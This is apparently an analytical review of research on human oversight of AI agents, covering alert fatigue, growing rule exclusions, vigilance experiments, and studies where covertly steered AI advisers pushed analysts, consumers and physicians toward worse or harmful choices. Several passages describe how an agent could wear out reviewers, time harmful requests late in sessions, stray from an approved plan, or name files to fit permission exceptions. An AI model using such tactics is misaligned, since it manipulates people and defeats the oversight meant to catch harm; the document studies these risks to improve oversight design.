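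The team learned about those four attacks in other ways, and none had an overlooked alert behind it. If the analysts often overlooked good alerts, some attacks like these would probably have had one. But four cases can't rule out much, and the records don't include attacks that nobody discovered. Some of the alerts with unknown causes could belong to those undiscovered attacks.

The usual example of an overlooked alert comes from the 2013 theft of customers' card data at the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a new detection tool flagged the malware and the company's team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suggest that the alert may have been met with scepticism. That is plausible, but one incident can't show how often scepticism leads teams to overlook alerts.

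Researchers have rarely measured how well analysts judge individual alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of one security operations centre on real alarms from that centre, asking whether each indicated a security problem. They answered correctly in 83% of cases but could seldom justify their answers correctly. The 83% figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms, and it doesn't show how well the same people would do after several hundred alerts.

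Ndichu and colleagues define a measure of alert fatigue as an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy later on. As evidence that accuracy declines, they cite analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. Their survey covers 87 core studies of software for filtering, ranking and combining alerts, of which only a small subset tested a system in a working security centre. They also found that tests of filters in real use seldom report any defence against attackers who deliberately make their activity look harmless. An earlier review by Tariq and colleagues, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025, groups the field by whether software automates analysts' work, augments it or collaborates with them.

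Industry surveys report more dramatic figures. Chuvakin, in *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, collected several and complained that many were conflicting or useless. According to one, 40% of security teams ignore alerts entirely, and according to another, teams ignore 62% of the alerts they receive. Neither figure measures how many of the ignored alerts mattered.

Medicine has the same measurement problem. When software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact, the doctor can override the warning, and often should, for example if the patient has taken both safely for years. Suppose doctors at one hospital override 90 of 100 warnings and 5 of those overrides are wrong, while doctors at another override 50 of 100 and 20 are wrong. The doctors at the first hospital override more warnings but make fewer mistakes when they do. To discover this, a second clinician has to check each decision against the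 patient's records. Companies could similarly investigate a random sample of the AI agent actions that people approved, which would be more informative than the approval rate alone.

### When a muted alert stays muted

An analyst tired of a noisy rule can also change it, usually by adding an exclusion. An exclusion tells the software not to raise an alert in certain circumstances, such as when the suspicious activity comes from the company's backup program.

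*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) examined what happens to these exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. It keeps every version of every rule. Over nine years, 2,355 rules had their logic revised, 8,234 times in total. The researchers wrote a program to compare each version with the previous one. It counted a revision as a suppression if it expanded the exclusions without widening the rest of the rule to cover more activity.

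The program found 1,642 suppressions and 304 revisions in the opposite direction, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average number added per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, so the growth is not only due to a larger collection of rules. One of the researchers classified 120 revisions by hand to check the program. Of the suppressions that could be judged, 83% were genuine, and the program appeared to catch about 91% of all genuine ones. More than a fifth of the sample was too ambiguous to classify.

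Most exclusions stayed in place. Of the 1,584 that the researchers could follow, maintainers had removed 203 by April 2026. The researchers estimate that 86.7% of exclusions last at least three years, after adjusting for those added too recently to follow for that long. About three-quarters of the removals happened within the first year.

One rule raises an alert when a program loads a Windows component for managing backup copies of a disk. Backup software does this legitimately, but ransomware also does it just before encrypting the victim's files. The rule has had 27 exclusions. Twenty-four remain, and maintainers replaced the other three with equivalent exclusions spelled differently. In October 2022 a maintainer excluded all programs in the two standard Windows folders for installed software, and left a comment asking users to replace these exclusions with ones for the specific programs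 they run. The broad exclusions were still there three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and U suggest that nobody revisits exclusions because analysts reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exclusion stops it from firing in the circumstance that needs reconsidering. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit the explanation that most exclusions survive because they are correct.

The researchers checked whether maintainers took more care where a mistake would do more harm. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering a particular attack technique, 63 (89%) remained in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) where other rules also covered the technique. The difference is well within chance, but with only eight removals in the smaller group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

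Excluding a pattern from a detection rule can do more damage than the fatigue that prompted it. For example, an analyst's chance of recognising a certain attack might fall from 80% in the morning to 50% by late afternoon, then recover by the next morning. If the analyst instead excludes the pattern, the rule no longer alerts anyone on the team to that attack at any hour, even after the analyst has left the company. If the rule is in a shared collection, the exclusion also spreads to organisations that copy it, which may not use the software that caused the unwanted alerts.

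Attackers can read the public exclusions too. The researchers calculated that, by choosing a suitable filename, a program without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that name a file or folder. They did not observe any attacker doing so.

Training an alert filter can also make an analyst's bad decision permanent. According to Ndichu and colleagues, developers often train these filters on analysts' past decisions. If a tired analyst closes an alert about a real attack as harmless, that alert enters the training data as an example of something to suppress.

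### How far the findings apply to AI agents

Most of the alerts in these studies came from imperfect rules and routine activity. Some came from attackers, but with no sign that they were trying to exhaust the analysts. The studies therefore don't establish an upper limit on what an agent could achieve by wearing its reviewers out.

In the Illinois case, the number of alerts made the attack easier to notice. The average machine produced 0.14 alerts in a four-hour window, and the hijacked server produced 1,100. An agent would stand out in the same way if it suddenly began asking for approval far more often, but not if it had always asked often.

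An attack usually continues if nobody looks at the alert, whereas an AI agent waiting for permission usually stops if nobody answers. The danger with agents is therefore a reviewer who approves requests without looking at them. A developer reviewing requests may have more reason to do this than a security analyst has to close an alert without looking, because refusing a request often holds up the developer's own work.

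The evidence that attention declines under a heavy load of alerts comes mainly from analysts' self-reports. These justify taking fatigue seriously, but they can't be used to estimate how often a reviewer misses a real threat, on the first decision or the three-hundredth. The evidence on workload is stronger because it comes from logs, and a company can do the 19-second calculation for its own reviewers before it deploys an agent. Agent monitoring will probably also produce a high share of benign triggers, since agents often do things that would be harmful if nobody had asked for them. More accurate detection alone won't remove those alerts.

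The findings on exclusions require only that adding an exception is easier than reviewing it later. They don't depend on analysts' memories or on anyone intending to cause fatigue. Standing permissions for AI agents are also easier to add than to review later. A reviewer who is tired of approving Python commands might turn off the approval prompts for them. The agent could then run any Python script without approval, including one it had written itself. Limiting the exception to a particular filename would be little safer if the agent can name its own files.

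The ratio of 5.4 to 1 and the three-year survival rate come from one public collection of rules, and a company's own permissions may accumulate faster or slower. The company can measure this by recording when reviewers add and remove permissions. It can also check which permissions an agent could satisfy just by choosing a name.

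## Experiments on people approving a long series of actions

Security centres rarely know how many attacks their analysts missed, but a researcher who plants the targets in an experiment can count every miss. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with dials and pictures, and Anthropic ran one in 2026 with an agent's permission prompts.

### The clock test

In the Second World War, British radar operators hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched, despite their training and obvious motivation. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth took it on.

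*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the simple substitute for a radar screen that Mackworth used. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

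People missed more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low. According to the National Academies chapter, accuracy initially dropped by about 10%, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. A break restored performance completely. In another condition, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and they improved sharply. But performance didn't change when the experimenters warned people that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and to expect more signals.

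Many later experiments found the same decline, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology in *Advances in vigilance research*. But in several experiments where people watched between 6 and 36 sources, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. People also miss more signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of all events.

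Researchers still disagree about what declines during long periods of watching. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, traces the dispute to 1963, when one team found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal and another found that they became worse at recognising one. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found the second effect, a loss of sensitivity, in most of them. The 2025 review also raises the possibility that observers sometimes stop looking.

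Lapses like that are easy to mistake for both of the other explanations. Suppose a reviewer flags 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1. If the reviewer starts approving half of all requests without reading them, the two rates fall to 42% and 8%. The formulas would then give a d′ of 1.2 and a threshold of 1.4, even though the reviewer still judges the requests they read as well as before.

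### When the target is rare

Mackworth's participants had to catch a brief movement, but a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Experiments on visual search are a closer match. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published the best-known one in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures designed to resemble X-rays of luggage. When half of the pictures contained a tool, they missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. (Wolfe's later review gives the lower figure as 2%.)

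False alarms fell as misses rose, so rarity seems to have raised the volunteers' threshold. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe (2016) says that this is an important part of the explanation but not all of it. He also reports an experiment in which radiologists read 100 breast X-ray cases, half of them with cancer, in a special session. Over many months, the researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's ordinary work, where cancer was rare. There the radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, more than double the rate in the special session. The cancers were fairly subtle, so the figure doesn't measure the hospital's usual performance.

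Dangerous commands probably make up much less than 1% of an agent's requests. A mobile game about baggage screening gives some idea of how often people spot such rare items, because its players produced about 200 million trials. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which could explain part of the gap.

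Some of the misses in these experiments may come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the tool search with 20 people. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half of the pictures contained a tool, and 31% when only 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed only 4% and 10%, respectively. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They also conclude that rarity has no effect once people can correct themselves. That is too strong, because a test on ten people could easily fail to detect a real increase from 4% to 10%.

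A developer who approves a deletion and notices the mistake half a second later is usually in the same position as the group without the extra key, because the command may already have run.

Other attempts to find the effect have failed. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect either. They point out that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while their own volunteers averaged under three seconds per picture. Haste can't be the whole explanation, since Wolfe's group found that misses stayed fairly high when they penalised people for answering too fast. Still, a developer answering prompts in the middle of a task probably works more like Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers than like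 a radiologist.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work with its agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

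The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. With this many testers, the sampling error on the overall figure is about two percentage points either way.

Testers who saw the command early in a session approved it about 83% of the time, and a long session raised that by only 12 percentage points, so fatigue during the session can't be the main reason they approved it. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have recognised the danger. Their expertise is unclear, because Anthropic's article calls them professional testers and its chart caption calls them developers. But the danger must have been fairly visible in most cases, because the company's monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

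The testers did far worse than Wolfe's volunteers, but the volunteers knew they were looking for tools, and nobody had told the testers to look for danger. Wolfe describes a closer parallel, in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lung nodules and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. A developer reading a prompt is probably checking whether the command will get the task done, and may not notice that it would also delete something important. Not warning the testers makes the result more relevant to ordinary users and less relevant to a security reviewer whose job is to look for harmful commands.

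The decline from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor decided when to show the command. If the vendor showed it after a fixed amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be the ones who approved fastest, and they might have missed it on their first prompt too. The late commands probably weren't any harder to recognise, since the monitor did equally well on them. If no group did better than the early one, at most about 300 testers can have seen the command after 50 prompts, and about 15 of them blocked it.

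Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them throughout, d′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, and the late testers could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If that rate instead fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at about 0.9, and the testers only became more reluctant to refuse anything.

The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was destroyed, while refusing a command might have delayed a task they were being paid to finish. People protecting their own files might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and few of them probably faced deadlines as pressing as those in real work.

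Anthropic published the result in an article announcing that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. Favourable presentation alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 13.6%. But the choice of commands, tasks and instructions could have affected the figure a lot, and the article doesn't list the commands. An outside team could repeat the experiment fairly easily, because it needs only an altered prompt and a record of the answer.

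The dangerous text also came from the researchers rather than from an agent trying to mislead anyone, so the experiment didn't measure persuasion or framing. The results do limit how much either could reduce detection. If a reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands without any misleading explanation, even a perfectly misleading one can't lower detection by more than 13.6 percentage points, and after 50 prompts the limit is about 5 points. A study of persuasion that used reviewers like these would find a small detection loss however persuasive the agent was, because they would approve most dangerous commands anyway.

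### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

When users review a plan, they judge whether the agent has understood what they want, which they know better than anyone. They also see the plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change. Permission prompts usually interrupt work in progress and require users to decide on a technical detail, such as whether to run a script they haven't read. Refusing may just leave them with an unfinished task.

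But most of the rejected plans were probably harmless ones that the user wanted done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger in plans. Plans need changing far more often than commands need blocking, so even a user who read both with equal care would reject more of the plans. To test whether people look for danger more carefully in plans than in commands, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others.

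Reading a plan carefully also protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent could get a sensible plan approved and then depart from it in a command that the developer barely reads.

### Does the design of agents wear reviewers out?

Mitchell and colleagues blame much of this inattention on the way companies build agents. They argue that the person using an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent decides when to interrupt and what to show. When the questions are frequent and nearly all routine, people answer them out of habit and don't easily switch to careful thought when an unusual one arrives. Over time, people who leave the work to the agent get less practice at it and understand the project less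 well, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

The number of approval requests is a design choice, and more requests can mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* concludes this from a model of a reviewer who tires, and Anthropic's figures help show how it could happen. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session. One design requests approval for the 20 that look riskiest, which include 90% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer blocks 17% of the harmful actions they see, this design stops about 15% of all harmful actions. Another design requests approval for all 200. If the reviewer blocks 17% of harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, this design stops only 8%. The example assumes that the requests caused the whole decline in Anthropic's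 study, which may not be true.

The long-term part of the argument has weaker support. Anthropic's study covered single sessions, so it could not measure whether skills fade over months. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on developers' accounts of their own boredom, older research about automation, and studies of people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays. None of this measures whether someone who has supervised an agent for a year catches fewer harmful actions than they did at the start.

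They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

Many users have adapted by turning off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These settings also affect the 97% approval rate, since the people most tired of prompts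 may no longer be answering many.

Other companies describe the same problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. It also reports that Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only the more serious or uncertain actions. All of these companies sell AI products that customers will like better with fewer interruptions, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

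A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refuses only harmful requests will approve 99.9% of them. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 times as many requests as that reviewer would, presumably for reasons such as disliking the agent's approach.

It can even be reasonable not to read the requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a careful 20-second review catches 80% of the harmful ones, a person would have to review 12,500 requests on average to stop one harmful action, which would take about 69 hours. The reviews would be worth that time if the worst outcome were a deleted customer database, but not if it were a lost scratch file.

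But people can't easily save their attention for the database. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things, even when they know the target is important. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise describes the effect as stubborn. Someone who has sensibly approved hundreds of harmless file edits may respond to the next request the same way, whatever it is. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests turn up at random, which wouldn't be true of an agent that saved them for late in a session.

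## Experiments on AI agents steering human judgement

Most testers in Anthropic's permission experiment approved a dangerous command even though nobody had argued that it was safe. When agents do real work, they also make recommendations, explain things and answer questions. Several recent experiments test how much this influences people's choices, usually by secretly giving an AI a side to argue for and comparing what people choose when the side changes.

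### An opinion set by coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and to stop it otherwise. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They worked on the data with Claude Code for about an hour.

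*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis that had no single right answer. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed after joining, or compare farms that joined with farms that didn't and adjust for other differences. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and count every farm equally or give large producers more weight. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study. A single choice could therefore push the result across the board's threshold.

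For each analyst, coin flips determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

The analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions. An analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time by chance, so comparing the two versions of the agent is more informative. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If no analyst chose an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined the choice in 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same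 choice either way, and the agent happened to favour that choice half the time, which brings total agreement to 86%.

Many analysts probably had not formed an opinion for the agent to overturn. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the agent gave its view first on 77% of decisions. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This comparison probably rests on fewer than 50 of the 200 analytical decisions.

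The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. That corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 35 points, so the effect could be negligible or large.

The agent's influence on the earlier choices about measurement may have mattered more, since those choices could shape the recommendation with little need for the agent to argue for it. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips behind those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

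The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most impressive one. The delay matters little for the main result, because even if all 17 had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would still have followed it on about 79% of decisions. It could matter more for borderline results, though researchers adjusting the plan to suit their data would presumably have got the 17-point result past the cut-off.

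### What the analysts' explanations reveal

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. 新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind calling this a classic case of subconscious manipulation.

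The evidence doesn't go that far. Someone who picks a method because of a good argument will normally repeat the argument when asked why, without saying who made it. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. But a manager can't tell from such a justification whether the analyst or the agent made the judgement.

An older experiment gives more reason to doubt what experts report about themselves. Researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as strongly as the students', an effect psychologists call anchoring. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, the students admitted the influence, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement. An AI agent that speaks first can set an anchor and give reasons for it.

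The coin-flip study used one task with invented data, and its agent had instructions to take sides. But ordinary agents also favor certain options. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Several teams using the same model could reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news article, reports that the researchers extend this warning to safety reviews of AI.

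### A defensible choice is different from a missed harm

Analysts who followed the agent made no mistake, because both options were defensible. Turner points out that such choices can change a recommendation even when all the code and calculations are correct. A reviewer looking for errors would find none, and detection loss does not apply when there is no harmful action to catch.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often an agent could talk a reviewer into approving something plainly harmful. The analysts had no strong reason to prefer one option, whereas a reviewer who sees that a command will delete a customer database has a very good reason to refuse. But some oversight decisions are judgement calls. An instruction to "clean up old branches" may or may not authorise a deletion on a shared server, and a reviewer who is unsure what the user meant has little more reason than the analysts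 did to prefer one option.

One part of the study came closer to testing for errors. The board had set a threshold, so each analyst's own estimate implied one recommendation, and the researchers counted how often analysts recommended something else. Analysts did so 23 percentage points more often when the agent argued for it, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.110).

### Advisers with a hidden aim

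*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser could give wrong advice. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend. For each situation, the researchers designed one best option and three worse ones, such as a product that didn't exist or one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the adviser.

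The neutral adviser tried to help the user. The second had a hidden aim. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up choosing a particular worse option, 50 for any other worse option and none for the best. The third also had a hidden aim and was given a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Decisions | Adviser | Moved to a worse option | Moved to the best option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
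|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the results section of an early version. Its abstract gives the neutral adviser's first figure as 35.8%, which would shrink the financial gap from 33 points to about 26. *PNAS* published the final version in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the final version's main results: the advisers with hidden aims multiplied the odds of preferring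 the worse option by roughly five to eight, and moved preferences by up to 38 points in financial situations and 20 in emotional ones. When odds increase fivefold, the probability increases by a smaller factor. For example, a rise from 12.8% to 42.3% multiplies the odds by five and the probability by 3.3.

Adding manipulation tactics didn't reliably increase the effect, and in the financial situations more people mentioned a possible hidden motive. An agent seeking approval may therefore do better with plain, one-sided advice. Most participants called even the hostile advisers helpful, so a company also can't rely on reviewers' satisfaction to detect whether an agent is misleading them.

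People can also find an AI convincing without acting on what it says. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or without advice. They judged the AI more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. If some advisers encouraged giving and others discouraged it, their effects could have cancelled out in the average. Participants had real incentives in this experiment, whereas those in the study by Sabour and colleagues lost nothing by switching to a worse product.

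The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. A reviewer's decision is different from a change of view because the reviewer can often check the agent's claims against a record.

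### Physicians steered towards harmful treatment

The closest existing test of missed harm is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026). In it, 225 physicians from 42 countries diagnosed and treated anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain conditions. Experts had agreed which options were correct and which were harmful. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards the correct options and the other towards the harmful ones.

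With the helpful AI, physicians made the harmful choice in 2% of the decisions the researchers had targeted. With the hostile AI, that rose to 49%, and the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

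The physicians could still tell good treatment from bad when an AI argued for either one, but not well. They ended up at the AI's target 83% of the time when it was correct and 49% of the time when it was harmful. If rejecting a harmful target counts as a catch and rejecting a correct one as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of about 1.0.

The researchers compared harmful advice with good advice and had no group of physicians working without AI, so the 47-point difference isn't a detection loss. If physicians working alone would have made the harmful choice 10% of the time, the hostile AI would have raised that rate by 39 points and the helpful AI would have lowered it by 8.

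A reviewer also has an easier task than these physicians, who had to find the right treatment themselves. The reviewer can refuse a suspicious action without knowing what the agent should do instead. That should make harm easier to stop, provided the reviewer is looking for it.

### Errors that experts leave in place

Experts also miss a machine's errors when the machine offers no argument. The Transmitter describes a mammography study in which 50 professional readers examined breast X-rays with and without software that helps detect cancer. The six most skilled readers caught significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. But six readers is a very small sample, and if the researchers chose them for their scores without the software in the same study, some of those scores were probably high by luck and would have fallen anyway.

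Simply labelling a score as an AI's can make experts worse at correcting it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores, labelling each score as a person's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark with the AI label than with the human one. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

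Playing down a risk is like giving a lenient score, so the result is mildly reassuring about agents. It is less reassuring about monitors, because flagging a harmless action is like giving a harsh score, and reviewers may defer to the monitor too much. The researchers attribute over half of the effect to experts crediting the AI with more ability and responsibility. Because every expert saw a wrong score, the experiment can't show how much better they would have marked without seeing any score.

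Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while using a coding agent. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data contained no record of who had left, as participants were told in the instructions. By default, the agent created a stand-in for leaving from other columns in the data, then used those same columns to predict it. The model's accuracy looked excellent, at around 90% or more, but the model had only recovered the agent's own formula.

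Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model. Eleven of their notebooks contained this error, and none of those eleven participants had noticed it, although four counted as experts. This is partly to be expected, because anyone who noticed the error in time would probably have removed it. It is fairer to count all 20 participants, of whom only two, both data scientists, noticed the error or deliberately avoided it. Two participants asked the AI to check its work, one by having agents criticise each other's work and the other by asking the agent whether it had met the requirements, but both still submitted the error.

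People who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. Those who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their work, but it was no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said they usually would be, and none were more involved. A company that asks its reviewers how closely they supervise agents may therefore get answers that overstate it.

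People also missed errors for reasons other than the agent's writing. In separate tasks without AI help, participants looked for flaws in a finished analysis. Seventy percent caught a bad decision, stated openly in the text, about which people to exclude. Nobody noticed that the text discussed a negative correlation when the figures, such as −0.005, showed practically none. People who don't compare a claim with its evidence will miss some harmful actions, no matter who wrote the claim. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people from one company working under time pressure.

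The 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues also had people look for errors, and its main result is that they missed a larger share of them after the model was trained. People saw the model's answers both before and after training, so the increase reflects a difference between two ways of writing, not the effect of adding an explanation. Given the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found, the idea of testing people this way is now more useful than the experiment's numbers.

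### When following the agent makes sense

People may follow AI advice because it is usually good. IT之家 reports that in the coin-flip study, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 of them chose to work without the agent, so the two groups weren't randomly assigned. The percentages correspond to 6 flawed analyses out of 11 without the agent and 3 out of 50 with it, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the 11 may have differed from the rest in skill, motivation or familiarity with current tools. Even if the agent caused only half of the improvement, an analyst with no strong view on a choice would have been sensible to accept its suggestion.

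Following an AI can be sensible even when some AIs are hostile. With the rates from the physicians' study, and still assuming that physicians working alone make the harmful choice 10% of the time, physicians who use an AI will make that choice about 6.7% of the time overall if one AI in ten is hostile. They are therefore right to use it, but they will still make the harmful choice about half the time when the AI is hostile.

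That trade-off would suit a hospital that wants fewer harmful decisions overall, but not a company that employs a reviewer specifically to catch a hostile agent. A reviewer adds protection only by disagreeing with the agent when it is wrong, and someone who defers because the agent is usually right will find that hard.

The reply works best where people can tell how reliable the advice is and follow it accordingly. The physicians only partly managed this. They followed harmful advice less often than good advice, but still about half the time. They also had no warning that the AI might be working against them. A reviewer told to expect hostile behaviour might do much better, but none of these experiments tested that.

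### An experiment that would measure detection loss

A direct test would combine parts of these studies. Researchers would collect proposed actions from a real agent and have independent experts decide which are harmful. They would keep only the harmful actions that a careful reviewer could recognise from what is on the screen, so that the test measures reviewers' judgement rather than the agent's ability to hide harm. Then they would randomly assign reviewers to see the same actions in different forms.

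| What accompanies the action | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Only facts the reviewer can check | How much harm the reviewer catches unaided |
| The same facts and the agent's ordinary explanation | The effect of the agent's normal writing |
| The same facts and an explanation designed to win approval | The effect of deliberate persuasion |

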